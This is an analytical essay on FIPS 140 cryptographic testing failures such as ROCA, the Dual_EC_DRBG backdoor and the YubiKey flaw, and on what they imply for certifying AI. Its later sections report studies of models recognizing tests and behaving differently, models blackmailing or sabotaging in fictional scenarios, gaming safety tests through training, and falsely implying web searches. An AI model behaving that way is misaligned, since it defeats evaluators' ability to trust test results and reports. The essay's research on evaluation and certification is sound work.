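The figures people usually quote on module testing date from 2002. Easter (2002), in *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program and FIPS 140-2*, reported security flaws in about half of the modules NIST had surveyed and in about a quarter of the algorithm implementations. The module flaws involved physical security, random number generation or key management, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002). NIST gave newer figures in two 2011 handouts, *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* and *ITL’s Cryptographic Algorithm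 Validation Program (CAVP)*.

| Year | What laboratories tested | Sample | Had security flaws | Had documentation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Modules | 164 | 80 (49%) | 158 (96%) |
| 2002 | Algorithm implementations | 332 | 88 (27%) | 216 (65%) |
| 2011 | Modules | Not given | 61% | Not given |
| 2011 | Algorithm implementations | Not given | 8% | Not given |

NIST concluded from the 61% figure that, without the program, the government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented encryption. This assumes vendors would have sold exactly what they brought to the laboratory. Some probably would have, but a vendor already paying for outside testing may leave some of its own checking to the laboratory.

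The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. All the figures describe products whose vendors chose to submit them. To measure the program's effect, someone would have to count the flaws found after release in both validated modules and similar untested ones. The 2002 sample is also hard to interpret, because the program had issued over 275 validations by then and Easter did not say how NIST chose the 164 modules, and minor flaws count the same as disastrous ones.

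We also cannot calculate from these figures how many flawed modules the laboratories missed, because we don't know what share they detect. If they detect 80% of flawed modules, the 80 they found would imply a total of 100, and 20 would have passed with a flaw. If they detect 50%, the total would be 160, and 80 would have passed with a flaw.

The change over time is also hard to interpret. The share of algorithm implementations with flaws fell from 27% to 8%, perhaps because vendors had learned what the tests required, but the 2002 figure covers only four algorithms. The share of modules with flaws rose, but FIPS 140-2 had 36% more test items than the previous standard, so laboratories had more ways to find flaws. Still, laboratories found real flaws in a large share of products, and vendors corrected them before certification. This is good evidence that testing removes many ordinary mistakes,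 although the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Weak keys that worked perfectly

CMVP laboratories check whether a module conforms to the standard. According to Easter's presentation, the program did not require vulnerability assessment or design analysis. A tester could therefore meet all of the program's requirements without trying to break the module.

Such testing can miss flaws such as ROCA, which researchers disclosed in 2017. The flaw was in a software library that the chipmaker Infineon had shipped in its chips since at least 2012. Devices with those chips held FIPS 140-2 certificates, according to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a post on a security blog. Some also held certificates under Common Criteria, a separate international scheme for security products.

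The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and the method is secure because nobody can work out the primes from the product in a reasonable time. Infineon's library produced primes with a fixed structure, which gave attackers a shortcut. For example, large primes normally leave any of 400 remainders when divided by 1,000. If a generator produced only primes that left a remainder of 1, an attacker who knew the pattern could ignore 399 of every 400 candidates. Infineon's pattern was far more restrictive, and attackers could feasibly recover the private key from the public key alone, even for 2,048-bit keys.

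These keys worked normally. The numbers were prime, and the private key matched the public one, so a module that signed something and verified the signature would have found no error. Someone could find the fault only by looking for a pattern across many keys or studying how the library chose its primes.

Estonia suspended its national ID cards because of the flaw, which also affected other companies that had built on Infineon's chips. Yubico's *Security advisories*, for example, includes one from 2017 on Infineon's weak key generation. One faulty component can thus put the same weakness into many certified products.

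### Inputs that the official tests did not reach

*Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations* (Mouha and Celi, 2020) describes a more ordinary programming error, which sent 11 of the 12 hash functions in Apple's CoreCrypto library into an infinite loop on inputs of about 4 gigabytes or more. Digital signatures depend on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint.

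On each pass, the code subtracted the number of bytes it had processed from the number remaining, but it kept only the lower 32 bits of the number processed. For an input of exactly 2^32 bytes, those bits are all zero, so the code subtracted nothing and started again. An attacker could use this error to freeze a program that checks signatures on large files, without needing a valid signature.

Every CoreCrypto library with a FIPS 140-2 certificate at the time had the bug. One of those certificates, NIST's *Certificate 3433* (2019), was less than a year old. The official tests had missed the bug because they used inputs of at most 65,535 bits, about 8 kilobytes, and the smallest input that caused the loop was over 500,000 times longer. NIST's documentation had described a similar limit as adequate for detecting implementation errors.

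Apple fixed the bug in 2019, and NIST later adopted the test that Mouha and Celi proposed. The server sends a short pattern, which the laboratory repeats until it fills several gigabytes. But the test is optional, as Celi (2026) explains in *ACVP Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) JSON Specification*. A vendor has to request it and choose among inputs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 gigabytes. The specification's example requests only the 1 and 2 gigabyte inputs, which would not have triggered Apple's bug.

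A related bug shows how specific a test sometimes has to be. In 2011, the designers of SHA-3, a newer hash function, introduced the bug into their own code, which the programming languages Python and PHP later included. Programs often feed data to a hash function in pieces. If the first piece was 1 byte and the second was 2^32 − 1 bytes, the total overflowed a 32-bit counter and came out as zero. The check that the data would fit in the buffer therefore passed, and the code wrote far past the buffer's end. An attacker could use a carefully built file to run commands on the victim's computer.

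The large-input test cannot find this bug because it sends all the data in one piece. Researchers proposed a test in 2023 that splits the input, but *ACVP SHA3 and SHAKE JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) does not include it among its four test types. The vulnerable code in Python and PHP shows that a module could have had the bug and passed, though it does not prove that any certified module did.

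Better testing methods exist. A tool called KLEE found the SHA-3 bug through symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values would lead the program down each path (Mouha, *CVE-2022-37454*). Mouha (2023) applied such methods to the code of all five finalists in the competition that chose SHA-3. *Point Intervention* (2024) kept NIST's test format but used fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs, to help generate the test cases. This found bugs in Mozilla's NSS encryption library that Mozilla's developers have since fixed. NIST could therefore find more bugs without abandoning its present system, but it would have to keep adding new kinds of tests and make more of them compulsory.

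### A flaw that came with the self-tests

In 2019, the certified version of the YubiKey was less secure than the ordinary one. YubiKeys are small devices made by Yubico that people use to log in and sign documents. The certified models ran the self-tests that the standard requires each time they powered up. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) explains that in two firmware versions, those tests left predictable data in memory that was supposed to hold random values. The device then used that data in its first operations after powering up.

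The most serious effect was on ECDSA, a common signature method. Each ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number, *k*. The signature consists of two values, *r* and *s*, that satisfy

*s* × *k* = *h* + *r* × *d* (mod *n*),

where *h* comes from the message, *n* is a public constant, and *d* is the private key. An attacker who sees one signature has one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*. Another signature adds another equation but also another unknown *k*, so the attacker makes no progress.

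On the faulty YubiKeys, up to 80 of the 256 bits of *k* were predictable, so each affected signature could reveal about 80 bits of information about the private key. Four signatures would provide about 320 bits, more than the 256 needed to determine the key. This agrees with Yubico's warning that an attacker would need several signatures.

A statistical test of the random numbers could easily have missed this. If a tester had collected a million bytes after switching the device on, only the first ten would have been predictable. To find the flaw, the tester would have had to restart the device many times and compare the first few bytes from each restart.

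808bits blames the FIPS requirements for the flaw. That is partly fair, because only the certified models had it. But the standard did not require Yubico to leave test data in the buffer, and clearing the buffer would have met the same requirement safely. Certifiers should therefore test the final product with all the features that certification adds.

Yubico discovered the problem itself in March 2019 and knew of no attacks that exploited it. The affected versions lost their certification, and Yubico replaced customers' keys. Yubico says it began supplying corrected keys on April 30 and that recertification was still under way in June, whereas 808bits writes that the replacements could ship only after NIST had certified them.

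### Failures outside the tested part

The encrypted USB drives that made news in January 2010 had a much simpler flaw. To unlock one, the owner typed a password into a computer program, which checked it and then told the drive to open. Researchers at the German security company SySS found that the program always sent the drive the same string, whatever the password was (Nextgov, *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws*, 2010). Anyone who sent that string could read the files without knowing the password or breaking the encryption.

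Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that all the affected drives had level 2 certificates, but Nextgov's more precise list includes both certified and uncertified models from SanDisk and Verbatim, and uncertified ones from Kingston. Kingston recalled its drives, and the other two companies issued software updates.

NIST's initial analysis placed the fault in the software that authorized decryption, not in the module it had certified. SanDisk also blamed the application running on the computer, according to Dark Reading's *Secure USB Flaw Exposed* (2010). NIST added that it was investigating whether to change the certification process. A note on NIST's *Certificate #1306*, for another Kingston drive, excludes the software supplied with the drive from the validation. The note is accurate, but a customer who buys an encrypted drive expects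 the password to protect the data. Schneier on Security's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* observed at the time that people see a certificate and conclude that the product is secure.

A boundary can also exclude a type of attack. In 2024, researchers disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in how Infineon's chips computed ECDSA signatures. The calculation's duration varied slightly with secret values, and an attacker could extract the private key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The flaw affected certified YubiKeys, and owners could remove it only by replacing the device because they cannot update its firmware. The CMVP does not yet enforce requirements against such non-invasive attacks. According to 808bits, the flaw also went undetected in about 80 of the strictest Common Criteria evaluations, so adding such requirements would not guarantee that laboratories find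 every case.

Buyers can also choose to use a certified product in ways its certificate doesn't cover. An unnamed sales engineer cited in the same post claimed that over 90% of customers who buy certified hardware for storing keys switch off its approved mode. One person's estimate is weak evidence of how common this is.

### When the standard itself is wrong

A product can be insecure because it follows the standard correctly. Many people suspect that the NSA built a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST had approved. The generator was the default in BSAFE, a validated library from RSA Security.

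The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. At each step, it derives its output from *s* × *Q* and its next secret number from *s* × *P*. Outsiders who see the output should not be able to work out the next secret number. But suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *e* for which *P* = *e* × *Q*. Then

*e* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*.

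Anyone who knows *e*, the number relating the generator's two points, could multiply a value recovered from the output by *e*, get the generator's next secret number, and predict all its later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can find them in about 65,000 (2^16) guesses. Finding *e* from the two points is practically impossible.

The CMVP could not have caught a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG by checking more carefully. A laboratory compares a module's output with the output the standard requires, so a correct implementation reproduces any backdoor in the standard. A vendor that secretly used safer elliptic curve points would have failed the test. As 808bits points out, the certificates for modules with Dual_EC_DRBG were accurate the whole time.

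In November 2007, NIST began testing generators from the standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG. It withdrew its approval of Dual_EC_DRBG in 2014, after documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had raised suspicion about it. When NIST withdraws approval of an algorithm, it can move older certificates to the historical list. The Kingston certificate is there because of a later change in the rules on random number generators. The program can therefore correct a bad standard, but only after someone outside the testing process has shown that it is bad.

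### Certificates that name a bootloader

All these cases came to light because somebody examined one product or algorithm closely. In 2026, Ryan Hurst, a security specialist, tried to find weaknesses across many certified products at once. He built a database, the FIPS 140-3 Corpus, from the program's public records, including certificates, security policies, firmware versions, operating environments and the algorithms vendors claim. Users can search these records together and see which components many products share.

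One such component is U-Boot, a program that starts a device and loads its main software. Hurst writes in Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* that several modules list it. In some of them, U-Boot helps check that nobody has tampered with the firmware before the device runs it. It reads the firmware file, works out which parts the signature covers, computes their hash, verifies the signature, and selects what to run. Approved algorithms handle the hash and the signature, and ordinary code does the rest.

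Researchers at the security company Binarly recently found previously unknown flaws in the ordinary code of the U-Boot bootloader. The owner of a certified device cannot tell from the public record whether it is affected. A security policy may identify the bootloader only as "CNN35XX-UBOOT-4.03-03", a vendor's version number that need not correspond to any public release of U-Boot. The vendor may have copied the code ten years ago, changed it, left out the vulnerable feature, or added some later fixes but not others. To find out, somebody has to examine the software on the device or get evidence from the vendor.

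Hurst does not say how many modules list U-Boot and has not shown that any particular certified device is vulnerable. He also advises Binarly, which would gain if more companies paid for this kind of analysis. But he is right on the narrower point that a component's name and version are not enough to establish that its code is safe, particularly when vendors make their own changes. Buyers can still use the records to decide what to ask.

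### Which causes would recur with AI

The first laboratories to test AI systems would probably catch many problems. If 96% of encryption modules had errors in their documents in 2002, seven years after the program began, AI developers are unlikely to do much better when outsiders first compare their documents with their products. The laboratories would also find simple mistakes, such as a safeguard that someone forgot to switch on.

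Failures outside the tested part would almost certainly recur in AI certification, because an AI model often works through other software that can send messages, run code or change records. A laboratory could certify that the model requests a person's approval before deleting a file, even though the application around it approves every request automatically. This would be the same kind of failure as a USB drive unlocking without the correct password. Certifiers could reduce the risk by testing complete products, but they would have many more combinations to test.

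Gaps in the test inputs would recur too and would be harder to close. Apple's bug appeared at 2^32 bytes, a limit that programmers know to be dangerous, so NIST could write a test for it. Testers have no list of dangerous lengths or values for requests in ordinary language. The jailbreak behind June's export-control order was essentially a request to fix flaws in code, something ordinary users also ask for.

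The bootloader problem also arises with models that companies build from other companies' published weights. A certificate might name the original model, but fine-tuning can change its behavior, so the name would be no better a guide to safety than a vendor's U-Boot version number. A laboratory would have to test the modified model itself.

Flaws caused by compliance are harder to predict. They are most likely if developers make a separate government version with extra logging or filters, since fewer people would use it and notice problems. Developers could avoid much of this risk by selling everyone the same version.

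A bad standard is a greater danger for AI than it was for encryption, because researchers have much less experience measuring AI systems and may choose tests that have little to do with real harm. Every laboratory would then repeat the same error. NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, so outsiders could study it, but they cannot examine the classified benchmark that the June executive order calls for. A mistake in that benchmark could last until an official noticed it or a model that scored below the threshold caused harm.

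## Whether a learned system can be tested against a standard

A CMVP laboratory tests a module on only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. AES with a 128-bit key has 2^256 possible combinations of key and input block, too many for any computer to test. The common objection that nobody can test an AI model on everything users might ask therefore applies to encryption too. Encryption testing still works, but mostly for reasons that do not apply to language models.

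### Why a few inputs are enough for AES

The AES standard determines the correct output for all 2^256 combinations, so a known-answer test always has something to compare with. Most coding errors also affect a large share of inputs. AES replaces bytes using a fixed table of 256 entries, and encrypting one block with a 128-bit key takes 160 lookups in that table. Suppose a programmer typed one entry wrong. The chance that a random block avoids the bad entry is about

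(255/256)^160 ≈ 0.535.

The chance that ten random blocks all avoid the bad entry is 0.535^10, or about 1 in 500. For 20 blocks it is less than 1 in 250,000. A block that uses the bad entry will almost certainly come out wrong, and the tester will see the error at once. The code puts every block through the same steps, so its results on a few blocks are strong evidence about the rest. The coding bugs that official tests missed appeared only on unusual inputs, such as files of several gigabytes.

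The laboratory only has to establish that the module computes AES correctly. It does not have to judge whether AES resists attack, because cryptographers spent years trying to break the algorithm before NIST adopted it in 2001 and have kept trying since. A laboratory testing an AI model could not divide the work this way, because each model's behavior depends on its own weights. It would have to find out what the model does and also judge whether that is safe.

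### What a language model lacks

Nobody has written down the correct output for every request a language model might receive. Developers publish rules for their models, but even with a rule against helping anyone make a weapon, an evaluator must still decide whether an answer to a chemistry student counts as help. Two laboratories could run the same test, get the same answer from the model and grade it differently.

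The difficulty remains even where a correct answer exists. An engineer programming a computer to add writes one procedure for all numbers. Training instead adjusts a model's weights until its outputs score well on a large set of examples. The weights may encode the general rule, a collection of special cases, or something in between, and a tester usually cannot tell which. A model that gets one question right may therefore fail on another that looks the same to a person.

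In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently 18 models from leading developers answer questions that most people find easy. They wrote 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, those five averaged 85.8%, and the lowest score among them was 80.5%.

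These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reading images also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a model that handles only text would probably do better. The gap between the two scores is still a problem for a laboratory, because a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. An AES implementation always gives the same output for the same key and block, so the tester needs to try each pair only once.

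A standard for models would therefore have to specify how many tries count and how to combine them. If a model succeeds on 90% of tries and the tries are independent, then over four tries:

- the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1^4, or 99.99%;
- the chance of four successes is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

An agency that wants the model to process benefit claims should care about the second number. An official who wants to know whether the model can help someone design a weapon should care about the first, because a malicious user can keep asking. In tests for dangerous abilities, one success shows that the model has the ability, but a run of failures may only mean that the testers used poor prompts.

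### What 3,000 trials without a failure show

Suppose a laboratory sends a model 3,000 requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)^3000.

That chance is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%, and lower for any higher *p*. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate allows up to about 1,000 failures a day. This might be acceptable if the failures are clumsy translations, but not if they are instructions that help someone attack a power grid.

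Stronger guarantees quickly become expensive:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day still possible at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A laboratory can run three million short conversations automatically, but no staff could read them all, so another AI model would have to grade them. If the grader detects only half of the failures, each bound in the table doubles.

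The trials must also be independent, and test questions often are not. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of how models reason about space and physics, includes a question that nine of ten models got wrong, six of them with the same answer, and warns that treating such results as independent makes them look more precise than they are. The same applies to repeated questions for a single model. If the 3,000 requests are 300 situations in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the laboratory has only 300 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 1%, or 10,000 failures a day.

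### People who look for failures

The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of what the model will get in use, but someone who wants the model to fail does not choose requests at random. Suppose one way of phrasing a request defeats the model's safeguards, and ordinary users stumble on it once in 100 million requests. A laboratory that ran three million random trials would have about a 3% chance of seeing it. An attacker who found it by trial and error could reuse it and post it online, and the failure rate for anyone who copied it would be close to 100%.

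Laboratories can search for such weaknesses themselves, a practice called red-teaming. This gives them a record of effort, such as the number of hours that skilled people spent without success. No formula converts those hours into a failure rate, and a more imaginative team might still find a weakness. A standard could set a minimum effort by specifying the hours, the testers' qualifications and their access to the model, but two laboratories that both met this minimum could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

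### Testing on real conversations

For ordinary users, developers can make tests much more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI has tried on its own models. It has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
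2. Cut each conversation off just after a message from the user.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Count how often those replies contain each kind of misbehavior, and use the rates as a forecast for the new model.

After the release, the developer runs the same count on real conversations and compares the result with the forecast. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about which tools the model had used. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions before looking at the real rates.

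Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests on the kinds of misbehavior that both covered. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for its habit of using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. Overall, the method did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed.

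This improves on tests that people make up, but a purchasing officer could not rely on a certificate with an error of that size. The method is also weak at detecting rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of producing it even once.

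An accredited laboratory would also face the problem that the best data belong to the developer. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. So an outside laboratory could get a rough estimate without the developer's records, at least for a chatbot. Agents that edit files and send messages are harder to simulate because their next step depends on the state of other systems.

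A standard could require developers to file predicted failure rates before release and have a laboratory compare them with the actual rates a few months later. If a developer's predictions were repeatedly too low, there would be a public record of it.

### Models that recognize a test

Realistic tests also matter because models can often distinguish artificial tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations.

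A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. What a model believes a test is for therefore seems to matter more than whether it knows it is being tested.

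A laboratory that relied on those tests would have judged the six models too harshly, but it could not simply raise its scores to compensate. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect of test recognition varied in size and direction between models, so a good test result could be too optimistic for some models.

An encryption vendor could write a module that behaves differently in the laboratory, but the vendor would have to put that behavior in the code, where a reviewer might find it. An AI model can acquire such behavior in training without anyone intending it.

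*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said so often that it was being tested. A certification scheme for AI would need to allow for inconclusive results like this one, and it should probably withhold the certificate when they occur. Otherwise, models that are good at recognizing tests would be approved more easily than other models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recommend in *EvalDetectBench* that evaluators report, alongside each test's results, how easily models can recognize the test, and this would help buyers identify which scores to distrust.

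### Training to the test

If an encryption vendor keeps correcting its code until the module passes every AES test, the module will almost certainly implement AES correctly. Training an AI model until it passes a safety test provides less assurance, because the model may become good at that test without becoming much safer otherwise.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, showed this with models made by Anthropic, their employer. Their test put a model into fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material and tested them again:

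| Training material | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar cases in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar cases in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of the improved cases | About 1% |

The last copy scored almost perfectly on this test, but training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. The researchers got the same improvement on the test from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The copy trained on those conversations also did best in the broader audit. Two copies could therefore have nearly the same test score but behave differently elsewhere, and a laboratory with only the test could not tell them apart.

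A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained it on cases like the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there. In situations far from its training, though, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models from one company, and the audits cover only a finite set of situations. Still, the result is a direct warning to anyone who plans to certify models that pass a published list of behavioral tests.

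One remedy is to keep the test questions secret. NIST's new AITE program evaluates models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy stops a model from memorizing the answers, but it would not have prevented what Kutasov and colleagues observed, because their training set contained invented cases that resembled the test. A developer that knows what kind of case to expect can produce thousands of similar ones for training.

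Certifiers could keep the kinds of test cases secret too, and replace them every year. Developers would then know less about what they had to achieve, which would remove one of the main advantages of a public standard. It might be better to publish the broad requirement, keep some kinds of test cases secret, and give the laboratory access to the training data so it can check whether the developer trained on something very close to the published part.

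### What a standard can still specify

A laboratory can still certify the parts of an AI system that people designed. Security controls are the easiest to certify, and many safeguards are nearly as easy. A standard could require every request to pass through a filter before it reaches the model, and a tester could verify that no request can bypass the filter. The tester would still have to estimate statistically how many dangerous requests the filter catches, so the certificate should report the two findings separately.

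A standard can also set requirements for how a developer works. It could require the developer to write down its release criteria before testing begins, keep every test result, including the bad ones, and name the person who approved the release. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check a company's practices against its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice. They would also leave auditors free to choose their own metrics rather than confirm the ones the company prefers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, already sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI work, and certifiers assess companies against it. A well-run company can still release a dangerous model, so these certificates are useful mainly alongside tests of the model itself.

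Behavior can be certified too if the use is narrow enough. Suppose an agency wants a model to sort letters from the public into 12 categories and can tolerate errors on 2% of them. The laboratory could proceed like this:

1. It draws 2,000 letters at random from the past year.
2. Two employees agree on the right category for each letter.
3. The model sorts the letters, and the laboratory counts the errors.
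4. The model passes if the upper 95% bound on its error rate is below 2%.

With 25 errors, the observed rate is 1.25% and the upper bound is about 1.7%, so the model passes. With 35 errors, the observed rate is 1.75%, still under the limit, but the upper bound is about 2.3%, so the model fails.

This works because the agency has specified the task, the correct answers and the population of inputs. The certificate would cover one version of the model, with one set of instructions, on letters like last year's. If a new benefit brought in many letters on an unfamiliar subject, the certificate would no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list such conditions and to lapse automatically when the conditions stop holding.

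It also helps that few people gain anything from a misfiled letter. If the model approved payments instead, some applicants would look for wording that got them approved, and last year's honest applications would be a poor guide to what they would write. Statistical certification therefore works best for tasks where the people who supply the inputs have little reason to cause failures. That covers a lot of routine government work but not most of the catastrophic dangers the FRONTIER Act addresses.

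### The evaluation standards now in progress

Official work on AI measurement is under way, but none of it yet amounts to an AI equivalent of FIPS 140-3. Besides planning a general standard for AI testing, NIST has drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a program runs and scores. NIST took comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

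A companion report, AI 800-3, deals with the statistics. A benchmark score shows how a model did on one set of questions, but a buyer usually wants to know how it would do on other questions of the same kind. NIST calls the latter generalized accuracy and estimates it with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. NIST tried the method on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and reports that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. A laboratory could use the method directly in an exercise like the letter-sorting one. It doesn't help if the questions measure the wrong thing or differ in kind from users' requests.

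Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports its researchers' own findings on how reliably AI agents perform. Kelly and colleagues' results show why any purchasing standard would have to cover reliability.

Another NIST program, ARIA, moves away from fixed questions. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the program studies how AI systems perform in varied real-world conditions and combines feedback from human testers with experts' annotations. Its pilot covers language models. Human testers can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but different testers will notice different things, so ARIA's results will be harder to reproduce than a benchmark score.

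International guidance has similar gaps. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves out red-teaming, the problems specific to testing agents, and how to interpret results. Those are sensible limits for a first document, but an official deciding whether to certify a frontier model would need guidance on all three.

This work is mainly about measurement. A certificate also needs a pass mark, and statisticians cannot supply one because setting it requires weighing benefits against risks, as under the FRONTIER Act.

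### What interpretability and formal proof can add

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, could give a laboratory evidence that the answers alone do not contain. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 models with public weights. In one experiment, they reworded test material until the models' own answers no longer separated tests from ordinary requests. Simple detectors that read the models' internal activity could still separate the two almost perfectly. A laboratory that looked only at the answers would have wrongly concluded that the models had no information about whether they were being tested.

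Anthropic already uses interpretability tools before releasing models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company had an investigator with these tools review transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the internal evidence suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how, or in which direction, the model's behavior changed. The complaint is fair, because a reader who knows that 43% of the transcripts may be unrepresentative still can't tell whether the model is safer or more dangerous than it looked.

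For now, interpretability is most useful as a check on other tests. It can give a laboratory reason to doubt a good score, but it cannot yet show that a model has no dangerous tendencies, because a detector finds only what its makers trained it to find. A laboratory would also need access to the model's weights, which developers guard closely.

Formal proof can guarantee that a property holds for every possible input, which sampling cannot do. For an AI agent that can request payments through an ordinary program, engineers could prove that the program never sends more than $10,000 without a valid approval code. The proof would hold even if an attacker had complete control of the model's output. A laboratory could check it mechanically and get a result as clear as that of a known-answer test. The proof would not cover a stolen approval code, or a supervisor who approved every request without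 reading it.

Proving that the model itself is safe would require an exact definition of a harmful answer, and nobody has one. This remains an obstacle even though proofs are becoming easier to find as AI systems have become good at mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. Developers can partly avoid the need to define harm by limiting what a model can do, since "cannot send a payment without a code" is much easier to define than "gives good financial advice".

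## What should happen when a certified system changes

A test result or proof covers only the version examined, and developers keep changing their products. Under the CMVP's strict rule, if a vendor changes a module's code, the new version has no certificate until a laboratory has looked at it. NIST's advice to agencies is more flexible because the changed version is often safer.

### Getting a changed module certified

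NIST has 12 kinds of submission, one for new modules and 11 for changes to modules that already have a certificate. An accredited laboratory must handle all of them, even a correction to the vendor's contact details. The main kinds differ in how much the laboratory has to test again:

| Change | Laboratory testing | Certificate | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does not affect security | Tests for the affected requirements | Same number | Unchanged |
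| New operating environment | Algorithm tests on the new platform, and all regression tests | Same number | Unchanged |
| Fix for a published vulnerability | Tests for the affected requirements, and some regression tests | Same number, usually without the vulnerable version | Unchanged |
| Replacement of an algorithm that NIST is retiring | Tests for the affected requirements, and some regression tests | New number | Unchanged |
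| Update to less than 30% of the security features | Tests for the affected requirements, and all regression tests | New number | Five more years |
| Anything larger | Full testing, as for a new module | New number | Five years |

Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. NIST publishes lists of these tests in its *FIPS 140-3 Resources*.

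Suppose the vendor of a certified library speeds up a routine that has nothing to do with encryption. The laboratory must check for itself that the change is harmless, and it can ask to see the differences between the old and new source code. It then goes through every requirement that applies to the module, picks out those the change affects, and runs their tests in at least one operating environment. It does not have to repeat the algorithm tests, because it has confirmed that the change does not affect the algorithms.

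A validated cryptographic library needs further testing for a new operating environment, even if its code stays the same. The laboratory repeats the algorithm tests on the new platform and runs the full set of regression tests. If the library gets its randomness from the platform, that source needs its own validation in the new environment. The vendor may change only the code that the library needs to run there, and may not include unrelated bug fixes.

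The 30% limit on updates applies separately to five things: algorithms, keys and other sensitive values, approved services, self-tests, and the security-related states the module can be in. A vendor that changes 2 of 10 services can submit an update, but one that changes 4 of 10 must start again with a full submission. The limit is easy to check, but it doesn't account for how much each change affects security. The YubiKey flaw of 2019 came from data that self-tests left in memory, and a vendor could create a similar flaw by changing one self-test in 20. The regression tests are meant to catch flaws introduced by changes below the limit, although the faulty YubiKeys had passed full testing.

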